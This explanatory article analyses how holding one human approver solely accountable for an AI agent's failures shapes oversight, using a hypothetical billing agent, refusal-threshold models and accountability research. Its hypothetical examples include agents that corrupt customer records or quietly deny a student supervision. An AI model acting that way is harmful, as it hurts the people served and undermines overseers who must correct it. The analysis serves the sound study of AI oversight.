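# How making one person accountable for an AI system's failures affects the quality of oversight

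## What it means to make one person answer for an AI system's failures

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations usually give this work to a particular employee, the overseer. They often hold the overseer accountable, which means that the overseer has to explain any harm the system causes and may lose money, standing or a job over it. Psychologists, economists and safety researchers have studied how this kind of accountability affects people's conduct, mostly in settings without AI.

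A hypothetical software company uses an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks in many steps, with little supervision) to look after its billing system. The agent can read the code and logs and draft changes, but it needs permission from one employee, the approver, to alter the live customer database, install outside software or send anything out of the company. This makes it a restricted AI system, meaning one that has limited tools, access or actions and needs a person's permission to go beyond those limits. The approver sees each request on a screen, with the agent's stated reason, and can approve it, refuse it, ask for more detail or halt the agent altogether. When she takes the job, her manager tells her that she will have to answer for any harm the agent does.

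### What an overseer does

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does or the effects of its actions. That person might stop an action midway, reverse a bad decision or adjust the system's settings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk sufficiently, and divides it into two processes, monitoring and intervening, with error detection between them.

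For the approver, monitoring means reading the requests and the logs behind them. Detecting an error means noticing, for example, that a request to "clean up old records" would delete invoices that customers still dispute. Intervening means refusing the request, halting the agent or passing the case to the engineers. Gaube and colleagues say monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A screen that shows only a one-line summary doesn't give her that information. Even with the full log, she may miss the deletion command late in a long shift, or see it and assume it is routine.

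The two papers define the scope of oversight differently. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring system performance, which they treat as an extra duty that an overseer may also have. Gaube and colleagues include it but divide oversight into at least three layers. The approver works in the real-time layer. Developers who watch the agent's behaviour over weeks and retrain it do systemic oversight, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. The manager's phrase "any harm" doesn't distinguish between these duties. Taken literally, it makes the approver answer for a slow drift in the agent's behaviour that nobody asked her to look for.

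### Task, authority, accountability and liability

Four things are easy to run together in the approver's position, and they can come apart.

Making one person answer for an AI system's failures gives her a task. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls this role-responsibility, a term from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and proposes four tests for whether a role is fair: the organisation should state it clearly, it should suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with her other duties. An approver's role fails the last test from the start if her bonus depends on how many billing jobs the AI agent finishes.

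She may or may not have the authority and the means to do the task. Authority is permission to act, such as the right to halt the agent. Means are whatever else she needs for the action to work. Sterz and colleagues set out the requirements as conditions on the person:

- causal power, meaning that she can actually change what the system does or what comes of it;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and about which action would reduce the risk;
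- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull shift can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

On their account, the first three together make an overseer morally responsible, and adding fitting intentions makes her effective. They warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer control, such as a broken stop button or a decision that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option is still a real one. The approver can halt the agent, for example, even if that would stop all invoicing for a day.

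Accountability is the approver's expectation that she will have to justify her conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. The usual scholarly definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. The approver's forum is her manager, and after a bad enough incident it could be a court.

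Liability means facing a sanction for the failure. Porter and colleagues use the word for legal sanctions, either punishment or compensation, but it makes sense to count workplace equivalents such as dismissal or a lost bonus too. Since Bovens builds possible consequences into accountability, accountability and liability overlap, but a company can still separate them. It can require a full account of every incident and promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest one. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) take the separation further, arguing that a person in charge of an agent owes an explanation for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong. She may reply that her decision was right, or that it was wrong but excusable, and blame becomes an issue only if both replies fail. The manager's version, "Any harm will be yours", is harsher because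 it makes a person liable whether or not she breached a duty of care. Under the ordinary law of negligence, as Porter and colleagues set it out, she is liable only if she breached that duty and the breach caused the harm.

The approver can easily be accountable and liable without having the authority or means to prevent the harm. The head of sales may be able to overrule her refusals, or requests may go through automatically if she does not answer within a minute. The harm may also come from many requests together rather than any single one. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Over a week, it turns down one student's requests for supervision until the student has no supervision left. Each refusal looks harmless, and the pattern becomes visible only afterwards. Checking every action would defeat the purpose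 of having the agent. An approver who clears requests one by one would miss such a pattern too.

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, call this a misalignment of control and accountability. People can also have control without answering for how they use it, and they may pass the accountability to someone who lacks control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who receives it a "moral crumple zone". The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

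Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one. After an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that only the person nearest the accident was held criminally liable when well-documented engineering failures also contributed.

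### One person or several, outcome or process

Under sole accountability, only the approver answers for a failure. Under shared accountability, the engineer who set the agent's permissions and the manager who decided how many requests one person should handle might answer for it too. Sharing accountability is different from sharing the task. A company can have one person read the requests and several people answer for the result, or have two people read every request and hold only the senior one accountable.

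Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding more people responsible makes each of them less responsible. The person who sets an agent's limits and the company that supplied it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. This is a claim about what people owe, whereas the practical argument for naming one person is about how people behave when a colleague is also answerable. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they saw a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers, and they took this as a reason to define the roles more clearly. They identified the risk by writing the roles down, without observing anyone at work, and roles can be made clearer without making only one person answerable.

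Organisations also choose what the approver must account for. This can be procedures, performance or outcomes, according to *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a Cambridge University Press chapter. Outcome accountability judges her by what happened, while process accountability judges her by how she decided, including whether she opened the log, asked about the odd command and wrote down her reasons. The two verdicts can differ when luck affects the outcome. Suppose she approves a database repair after careful checks, knowing that one such repair in a thousand goes wrong, and this one does. She fails on outcome but passes on process. A colleague who approves everything unread, in a month when nothing goes wrong, gets the opposite result. The manager's sentence combines sole accountability with outcome accountability, so a study of only one of these features covers only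 part of the approver's situation.

### Two errors, and what else to measure

An overseer can let a harmful action through (a miss) or block a harmless one (a needless refusal). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of bad outputs as a signal detection problem, and Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring the same way. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence she wants before acting.

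For example, suppose the agent sends 1,000 requests in a month, 20 of which would do harm. Someone who approves every request is right 98 per cent of the time but prevents no harm, so accuracy is a useless measure here. Suppose also that the approver blocked 12 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones before anyone mentioned blame, and that she blocks 17 of the harmful ones after the manager's warning. That increase could have come about in at least two ways.

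| | Harmful requests blocked (of 20) | Misses | Needless refusals (of 980) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 12 | 8 | 40 | 2.0 |
| After it, more attentive | 17 | 3 | 40 | 2.8 |
| After it, merely stricter | 17 | 3 | 165 | 2.0 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is a standard measure of how well an approver tells harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the z-score of the share of harmful requests blocked minus the z-score of the share of harmless requests blocked. The attentive approver has become better at telling them apart. The stricter one is no better at it than before and has only lowered her refusal threshold, the probability of harm above which she blocks an action. Both miss three harmful requests, so a manager who counts only incidents would think they had improved equally.

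Needless refusals can cause harm as well as delay. If the agent asks to install a security patch and the approver refuses, the system stays vulnerable. Gaube and colleagues list the potential harm of an incorrect intervention among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible. Their most demanding standard, which they call synergy, requires oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI. But an approver who misses a harmful action tends to be named in an incident report, while a needless refusal causes a delay that probably nobody investigates.

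Error counts alone are still not enough to assess an approver, because serious harm may be so rare that a year's record mostly reflects luck. The assessment should also include what the approver opens, reads and checks, and whether she reports problems honestly. In the Dagstuhl framework, the real-time overseer passes problems on to the developers, who can fix the cause, but an approver who is penalized for every miss has a reason not to report her near misses. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that patient safety investigators should avoid even the word "cause", because it is strongly associated with blame and liability.

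The remaining criterion is whether the overseer's refusals, halts and restrictions follow the evidence about what the system does. They can fail to do so even without pressure from above. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs on purpose to feel needed.

### Two rival expectations

The hope is that a person who answers alone for an AI system's failures will pay more attention, for example by reading the log, because nobody else will catch the error. Grote and colleagues write that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so. Sterz and colleagues expect that feeling accountable could push overseers to inform themselves, stay alert and keep their intentions in line with the job. Both claims are theoretical. Grote and colleagues note that research on accountability rarely considers whether the accountable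 person has enough control, and the few studies they found suggest that autonomy at work reduces the stress of being accountable.

The other expectation is that she becomes rigid, defensive or adversarial. A defensive decision protects the decider from blame although another choice would serve the purpose better. Sterz and colleagues give an example in which defensiveness leads to too little intervention. Overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave bad outputs standing because they fear they could not justify the override. The approver has the opposite incentive, since she can be blamed for her approvals but mostly not for her refusals. The error a frightened overseer tends to make should therefore depend on which decision she expects to have to explain.

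If the hopeful view is right, sole accountability is likely to reduce misses without a matching rise in needless refusals, and the approver is likely to check more and keep reporting what she finds. If the pessimistic view is right, misses may also fall, but the approver is likely to refuse more actions needlessly and report less, and the limits on the agent are likely to tighten regardless of its record. Both views could be true of the same person. For example, an approver might read every line of the log and still refuse anything she couldn't explain to her manager.

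## Models of an overseer who answers alone

An approver who considers only the consequences for herself will refuse more requests if a wrong approval would hurt her more or a needless refusal would hurt her less. Economists have worked out the effects of this kind of calculation for tax inspectors, utility regulators and building contractors, but not for people who oversee AI systems. Their models leave out fear, pride and tiredness. They still help because they separate how much the approver stands to lose from which mistake would hurt her more, while the manager's warning changes both at once.

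### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that a request would do harm, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a needless refusal. Approving the request costs pM on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p)F on average, since a refusal is needless only if the request was harmless. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

The refusal threshold is F/(F + M). It is 50 per cent if both errors are equally bad, and it falls as misses become worse relative to needless refusals.

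Suppose a miss does the software company 100 units of harm and a needless refusal does it 5. Its threshold is 5/105, or 4.8 per cent. The approver expects to be held responsible for all the harm from a miss, so she feels the full 100 units. The delay from a refusal falls mostly on other people, so she feels only 0.5 of those 5 units. Her threshold is 0.5/100.5, or 0.5 per cent.

Suppose there are 1,000 requests in a month, of which 900 carry a 0.1 per cent risk of harm, 80 carry a 2 per cent risk and 20 carry a 20 per cent risk.

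| Rule | Requests blocked | Expected misses | Expected needless refusals | Cost to the company | Cost the approver feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 650 | 650 |
| Block above 4.8% | 20 | 2.5 | 16 | 330 | 258 |
| Block above 0.5% | 100 | 0.9 | 94.4 | 562 | 137 |

The approver blocks 80 more requests than the company would. Those refusals prevent 1.6 expected failures, which saves the company 160, but they also hold up 78.4 harmless jobs, which costs it 392, leaving it 232 worse off. The approver's own costs have nearly halved. The company is still better off with this overcautious approver than with nobody, since approving everything would cost it 650.

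These numbers are invented, and the size of the loss depends on how many requests fall between the two thresholds. If no request had a risk between 0.5 and 4.8 per cent, the approver and the company would block the same 20 requests, and her bias would do no damage.

### What concentrating the blame changes

Suppose the company used to spread blame over five people and now puts all of it on the approver, so that each kind of mistake hurts her five times as much as before. Her threshold becomes 5F/(5F + 5M), which equals F/(F + M), so she blocks the same requests as before. In this model, asymmetric blame causes the distortion, and concentrating blame on one person doesn't by itself make it worse. A real reorganisation might also change the ratio of F to M. If the blame for misses moves to the approver while complaints about delay still go to her manager, M rises for her and F stays the same.

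Concentration does change how much she gains by reading the full log before she decides. Suppose the log would tell her for certain whether a request is harmful, and the effort of reading it counts as a loss of 1. If she doesn't read it, she picks the option with the smaller expected loss, either pM or (1 − p)F. Reading lets her avoid that loss, so it is worth the smaller of the two amounts.

For a request with a 2 per cent risk, the company's amounts are 2 and 4.9, so reading is worth 2 to the company, and it would want the approver to read. Her amounts are 2 and 0.49, so reading is worth only 0.49 to her, and she refuses the request unread. The same happens with requests that carry a 20 per cent risk, where reading is worth 4 to the company and 0.4 to her. Asymmetric blame makes her less attentive as well as stricter, because she loses so little by refusing a request without reading it.

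If the company tripled both of her penalties, reading would be worth 1.47 and 1.2 to her on these two kinds of request. She would then read all 100 of the risky ones and make no mistakes on them. If the company instead raised only the penalty for a miss, tenfold, her threshold would drop to 0.05 per cent and she would refuse all 1,000 requests without reading any. On these assumptions, whether a solely accountable person studies the log depends on whether she is also penalized for refusing.

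### Risk aversion and capped penalties

The calculation so far treats a loss of 100 as exactly 20 times as bad as a loss of 5. A risk-averse person finds it more than 20 times as bad. A common model of this is an exponential formula, which *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) also uses for employees. Here, a loss of L feels like e^(rL) − 1, where r measures how strongly the person dislikes risk.

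An approver with r = 0.02 who feels the company's own costs, 100 and 5, so that her blame isn't lopsided, has a threshold of 1.6 per cent instead of 4.8. If a colleague took half of each cost, her threshold would be 2.9 per cent. She would therefore approve a request with a 2 per cent risk if she shared the blame, but refuse it if she answered alone. With this kind of risk aversion, concentrating blame on one overseer can make her stricter even when the ratio of the two costs stays the same.

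Caps on penalties have the opposite effect. A person can lose only so much, perhaps a bonus or a job, whatever the damage. Suppose the company caps the lopsided approver's loss from a miss at 10 and leaves her loss from a needless refusal at 0.5. Her threshold rises to 0.5/10.5, which matches the company's own 4.8 per cent, so she is no longer too strict. But she now has less reason to read the log of a request with a 2 per cent risk, because reading it is worth 0.2 to her instead of 0.49.

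It also stops working when the stakes grow. If a request could wipe out the customer database and cause a loss of 10,000, the company would want to refuse it if the risk were above 0.05 per cent. The approver, who can't lose more than 10, would approve it at any risk below 4.8 per cent. For the worst failures, an overseer who thinks only of her own losses may be too lenient even though nobody shares the blame with her.

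### Duties that nobody measures

A company can penalize an error only if it notices the error, and it doesn't notice most needless refusals. It can also hardly tell how carefully the approver reads. Holmstrom and Milgrom study jobs like this, in which an employee divides her attention among several duties and the employer can measure only some of them.

In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a builder remodels a home. Finishing on time is easy to measure, while courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. They assume that attention to one duty comes at the expense of the other and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the builder attend only to punctuality. They prove that the best of the simple contracts they consider is a fixed wage, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because they also assume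 that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Their footnote on school tests describes a cruder case, in which the authorities caught a South Carolina teacher in 1989 passing answers to her pupils to improve her own performance rating.

A penalty for misses, like the punctuality bonus, applies to the part of the approver's job that the company can see. Letting useful work through and reporting near misses are harder to see, so on this reasoning she will neglect them. The model also implies that rewards should weaken as the performance measure gets noisier, so an approver's yearly incident record, which may be mostly luck, would be a poor basis for strong rewards or penalties.

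The fixed-wage result is an extreme one, though, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show how it can weaken. If work on one duty makes the other easier, rewarding the measured duty also helps the unmeasured one. This may well be true for an approver, because reading the log helps her both to spot a harmful deletion and to clear a harmless repair. A penalty for misses could therefore improve both decisions, but only if she responds by reading, and the previous calculation showed that she has an easier way to respond.

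Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask when an employer should forbid private activities at work, such as personal phone calls. They find that the employer should forbid more of them when performance is hard to measure and reward, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to poor measurement. They summarise this as the principle that responsibility and authority go together. "Authority" in their model means the freedom to pursue one's own business on the employer's time, so the result does not prove that an accountable approver needs the power to halt the AI agent. By analogy, it suggests that a company unable to assess its approver's judgement will replace that judgement with rules, such as a ban on approving any deletion.

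### Hostile enforcers and officials who avoid complaints

An overseer may be hostile to what she oversees even before anyone blames her for a failure. Prendergast (2007) argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* that some public agencies get better results from officials who are biased against the people they deal with.

The working-paper version, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), sets out the model. An official looks into a case and recommends whether a client should receive some benefit. Her employer can't see how hard she works, and she has little financial reason to work hard. But she is either friendly or hostile to clients, and she will work hard if accurate decisions affect them the way she wants.

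Clients differ in how much they want accuracy. A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if he needs it, so the best person to assess him is someone who cares about him. A tax cheat wants to escape an audit at least as much as an honest taxpayer does. Traffic fines fall in between, because a fine is about equally unwelcome to the guilty and the innocent. Here complaints tip the balance. People contest a fine that they don't deserve and keep quiet when an officer wrongly lets them off, so sloppy officers benefit them on the whole. Prendergast's condition for preferring a friendly official is

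b₁(1 − q₁) + b₀(1 − q₀) > 0,

where b₁ is what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit instead of a refusal and b₀ is what an undeserving client gains from a refusal, a negative number if he wants the benefit anyway. The terms q₁ and q₀ are the chances that someone corrects a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant. For a traffic fine, the benefit is escaping it. Put b₁ at 1 and b₀ at −1, and let complaints correct half of the wrongful fines while checks catch a fifth of the wrongful escapes. The sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the agency does better with a hostile officer.

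Agencies can't simply select such officials, because applicants know their own sympathies and employers often don't. When those sympathies vary widely, the job attracts the applicants the agency most wants and those it least wants, while people in the middle stay away. For example, someone who cares a great deal about illegal immigrants might join an immigration service to thwart its policy.

In the billing example, the nearest thing to a client is the department waiting for the AI agent to finish its work, which wants nearly every request to go through and can appeal against a wrongful refusal. Prendergast's reasoning suggests that the company might want a suspicious approver, but in his model suspicion helps only by making the official investigate harder. He assumes that the employer can see what she found and can require her to report it, so she can't recommend a refusal that contradicts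 her own evidence. An approver whose findings nobody sees can recommend such a refusal, and her hostility then lowers her refusal threshold and does the kind of damage worked out above. The case for hiring a sceptic is therefore much stronger where the company can inspect the evidence behind each refusal.

Complaints can also make officials too lenient. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that when an agency relies on complaints to supervise its staff, the staff have a reason to give clients what they want so that they won't complain. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) finds a similar effect in officials who care about the public good but also dislike criticism.

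In the discussion-paper version, Leaver (2007) describes a regulator who should be tough with an electricity company if its costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only a signal of them, which is more reliable if she is able. She cares about deciding well and about her reputation with future employers or professional peers. The company publicises her mistake if she is wrongly tough but stays silent if she is wrongly generous.

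For example, suppose able regulators read the signal correctly 90 per cent of the time and less able ones 60 per cent, and that an outsider thinks each type equally likely. If every regulator follows her signal, a tough decision raises the outsider's estimate that she is able to 60 per cent if it proves right and lowers it to 20 per cent if it proves wrong. A generous decision leaves the estimate at 50 per cent, because nobody learns whether it was right. After a tough decision, the estimate averages 56 per cent for an able regulator (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20) and 44 per cent for a less able one. A less able regulator who cares enough about her reputation will therefore sometimes be generous against her own signal. She won't always do so, because the outsider would then conclude that anyone who made a tough decision was able.

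Leaver notes that the bias reverses if the company publicises only wrongly generous decisions. The approver is closer to this position when incident reports cover failed approvals and nothing records needless refusals. She would then refuse too often, to avoid mistakes that others would see. If the head of sales complained about every blocked job while the harm from bad approvals took years to surface, she would approve too often for the same reason. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears when outsiders learn about both kinds of mistake or about neither. The model also implies that less skilled overseers will be the defensive ones, which a company could check by comparing overseers' refusal rates with their skill.

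Leaver's evidence comes from the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. She argues that commissioners with longer terms should worry less about what their next employer thinks, and so should open more price reviews when a utility's costs are falling. The rival theory, that industry buys regulators' favour over time, implies fewer reviews. Her estimates fit her theory. Reviews were about 12 percentage points more likely with six-year terms than with five-year terms where operating expenses were lowest, with no difference where they were highest. Household bills were also about 20 dollars a year lower for each extra year of term. This is decent support for the idea that officials avoid decisions that draw complaints. It doesn't bear on sole accountability, because the commissioners sit on boards and answer jointly. Term length is also only an indirect measure of how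 much they fear criticism.

### Gatekeepers

The approver's main power is to withhold permission, which makes the approver what lawyers call a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The classic case is an accountant who won't sign off a client's false accounts. Kraakman writes that in most settings this liability supplements penalties on the wrongdoers themselves.

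A fraudster who fears prison may give up before he reaches the accountant. The billing agent faces no such penalty, so if the approver alone answers for its failures, preventing harm depends entirely on her fear of blame. The developers and the manager who set the agent's permissions could make harmful requests rarer, but holding only the approver accountable gives them no reason to.

*Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) observes that a business deal usually has several gatekeepers, such as lawyers, bankers and accountants, and that earlier theory overlooked how they depend on one another. It extends the theory to cases where one gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud depends on the others, and compares these gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people whom the law treats as having caused one harm together. The approver depends on the engineer in the same way. If the engineer designs a log that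 leaves out deletion commands, the approver can read every line and still miss the deletion. Raising her penalty won't improve the log, but making the engineer answerable as well might.

A related worry is that the gatekeeper protects the company more than the public. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), on the outside experts that corporations hire to help them obey the law, objects to enforcers who treat a wrongdoer leniently because it relied on such experts. It proposes that a company should get this leniency only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least some transparency about their work. The proposal supports making gatekeepers answerable, but its purpose, unlike that of the manager's warning, is to stop a company from using somebody else's approval to reduce its own liability. A company that can point to one named approver may be trying to reduce its liability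 in the same way.

### The case for one answerable person

The strongest economic reason to name one person is that people who share a duty may each leave it to the others. If the approver of the earlier request with a 2 per cent risk now bears the company's full costs of 100 and 5, reading the log is worth 2 to her and costs her 1, so she reads it. If five people share those costs equally, reading is worth only 0.4 to each of them but still costs 1, so nobody reads it. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, which is also the title of a 1982 article by Bengt Holmstrom.

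A company could avoid the dilution by penalising each of the five in full, which fits the view of Baum and colleagues that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. Some free-riding would remain, because two people would have the same job. If the approver thinks a colleague has a 60 per cent chance of reading the log and catching any problem, her own reading prevents harm only in the other 40 per cent of cases. The value of her reading drops from 2 to 0.8, and she stops doing it even though she would bear the whole penalty.

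Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the stronger conclusion that an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task. Their proof starts with two employees who share many small tasks. The employer can divide the tasks between them so that each employee does as much work as before and each task gets as much attention. Each employee then bears the risk of bad luck on fewer tasks, which makes her cheaper to employ.

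The proof fits a company with two approvers who could each take half of the requests. It doesn't require one person to answer for everything the AI system does. It also leaves out the main reason for a second opinion, because the model assumes that an hour on a task from each of two people achieves exactly what two hours from one would. Holmstrom and Milgrom call their treatment of job design a first pass and list several limits. One, taken from Holmstrom's earlier work, is that when luck affects two workers alike, the employer can compare them and discount it. A company could make that comparison only if it had a second approver handling similar requests.

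Engineers traditionally do the opposite and add spare parts. If a component fails one time in ten, it and an independent backup will both fail one time in 100, and three such components will all fail one time in 1,000. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, recount that the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) doubted this works with people, because human checkers know about each other and so aren't independent. Sagan calculated that if each added person reduces individual reliability by about 15 per cent through social loafing, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

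The size depends on what the 15 per cent means. The table starts with a lone checker who misses one harmful request in ten, and gives the chance that everyone in the crew misses such a request.

| Checkers | Independent | Each loses 15 percentage points per added colleague | Each loses 15% of remaining reliability per added colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
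| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 16.8% | 4.2% |

If each member's reliability falls by 15 percentage points whenever someone joins, a crew of five is worse than one person. If it falls by 15 per cent of its current level, a crew stays better than one person until the eleventh member joins. Under either assumption a second checker helps, though far less than the engineers calculated. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust large crews but a weak reason to rely on a single overseer. Cymek and colleagues later measured such loafing in people who monitor automation.

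Checkers can also miss the same requests without any loafing. Suppose half of the lone checker's misses happen because the screen summary hides the dangerous command. A second checker who sees the same summary will miss those too, and the pair will miss about 5.3 per cent of harmful requests instead of 1 per cent. Neither making one person accountable nor adding a third checker prevents the misses caused by the summary.

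Calculations of this kind usually count only misses. But if any member of a crew can block a request, adding members also increases needless refusals. If one approver wrongly blocks 40 of 980 harmless requests, two equally fallible approvers whose errors are independent would together wrongly block about 78.

### Predictions and untested assumptions

These models suggest that the approver whose manager says "Any harm will be yours" will have fewer misses, refuse many more requests and read little more than before, as long as refusing has almost no downside for her. If the company also counted needless refusals against her, she would probably read more and refuse less. If it only made the penalty for misses harsher, she would probably refuse requests that almost nobody would call risky. If refused departments could complain while bad approvals stayed hidden, she would probably become lenient.

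Much of this depends on the claim that an overseer responds to the ratio of her two penalties. An experiment could test this by raising both penalties in the same proportion and checking whether refusals rise. If they do, risk aversion or dread is affecting her decisions, and concentrating blame is more harmful than the simple threshold suggests. The models also assume that she knows the probability of harm for every request. A real overseer has to guess, and after months without an incident she may guess too low, which would push her towards approval however much she fears blame.

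The reading example also makes sole accountability look better by assuming that higher stakes can make the approver read more but never make her read worse. Pressure might narrow her attention, or lead her to spend the time preparing a defence of a decision she has already made.

Hostility is the subject the models cover least. Prendergast's officials come to the job friendly or hostile and stay that way, and the approver with the 0.5 per cent threshold has no feelings about the AI agent. Neither model includes the possibility that being blamed for a system's failures makes a person resent the system.

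## Laboratory studies of people who must justify their judgments

In the economic models, a higher penalty can make the approver read more of the log but never makes her read it worse. Psychologists have tested whether real people behave that way. In a typical experiment, the researcher tells some participants that they will have to explain their judgements to someone, promises others anonymity, and compares how the two groups think and decide. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of these experiments, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people decide, though not always for the better.

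### The standard experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 participants for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants were told that their answers would be anonymous and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The rest were told that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. In this second group, some knew nothing about the other participant's politics, while others expected a consistent liberal or conservative.

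The researchers also had some participants write down their thoughts on each issue before taking a position and others afterward. They then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity", which measures how many sides of a question a person sees and how well they connect those sides. A participant who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and one who worked out when each concern should take priority scored 5.

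Tetlock and his co-authors predicted three ways people would cope with having to justify their judgments, and their results supported all three. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them, which takes little effort. People who didn't know the audience's views, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways because they had to prepare for objections from any direction. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

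The approver knows what her audience thinks, because her manager has told her that harm will be her fault and has said nothing about delays. The easy response is therefore to refuse any request that looks odd. Once she has approved a request, she also has a position to defend. If investigators first ask for her reasons after the database has failed, she is likely to justify her decision, whereas being asked before she decided might have changed it.

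The stakes were low, though, because the audience was another participant and people risked nothing worse than an awkward conversation. The experiment also compared people who had to answer for their opinions with people who didn't. The software company must instead choose between one accountable person and several, and laboratory studies of accountability rarely compare those two arrangements.

### When accountability improves thinking

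Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. This is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

- whose views they don't know;
- that wants an accurate judgement;
- that cares about how they reached the judgement more than about the particular outcome;
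- that is reasonably well informed;
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

The approver knows in advance that she will be accountable, and her manager is entitled to question her. But she can guess the manager's views, and the warning covers only outcomes. Laboratory participants were most thoughtful when their audience was unknown, which is one of the hardest conditions to reproduce at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that an unknown audience is unlikely in many real settings because people usually know the managers or voters they answer to.

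Under the right conditions, accountability has benefits that are directly relevant to oversight. Tetlock and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which accountable people relied less on first impressions, were less overconfident in their predictions about others, and took more account of the pressures on other people. An approver's first impression of a request comes largely from the reason the AI agent gives for it. If she kept an open mind until she had read the log, she would be more likely to notice that "clean up old records" includes invoices that customers still dispute.

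But thinking harder can make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had people make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. Irrelevant details tend to make predictions weaker than the useful information justifies, which psychologists call the dilution effect, and this effect was larger in accountable people. The same could happen to an approver who carefully reads a hundred lines of log and finds one dangerous command, because the other 99 lines may make the request feel more ordinary without making the command safer.

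Professionals don't always respond as students do. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, an approver might fill her written reasons with the facts her manager cares about and leave out the ones that matter most to the decision.

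A later review, Hall (2015), lists other harmful effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are demanding, and a company that simply announces that someone is accountable has not met most of them, so it would be a mistake to treat these harms as rare exceptions to a generally helpful effect.

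### Standing by a decision that is going badly

Some of the approver's decisions stay in effect beyond a single request. She might give the agent standing permission to repair customer records, then find a month later that the agent has started to corrupt some of them. She now has to decide whether to withdraw a permission she herself granted.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play managers making an investment. Those who were personally responsible for a choice that had turned out badly put the most additional money into it. Because they had made the original decision, they had a reason to hope that more money would prove it right.

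Fear for one's job can make this worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. The approver's situation is fairly similar, and the result goes against the idea that blame always makes people cautious. Fear might make her refuse new requests while she defends a dangerous permission she has already approved. A company that counted only her refusals would miss her defence of earlier approvals.

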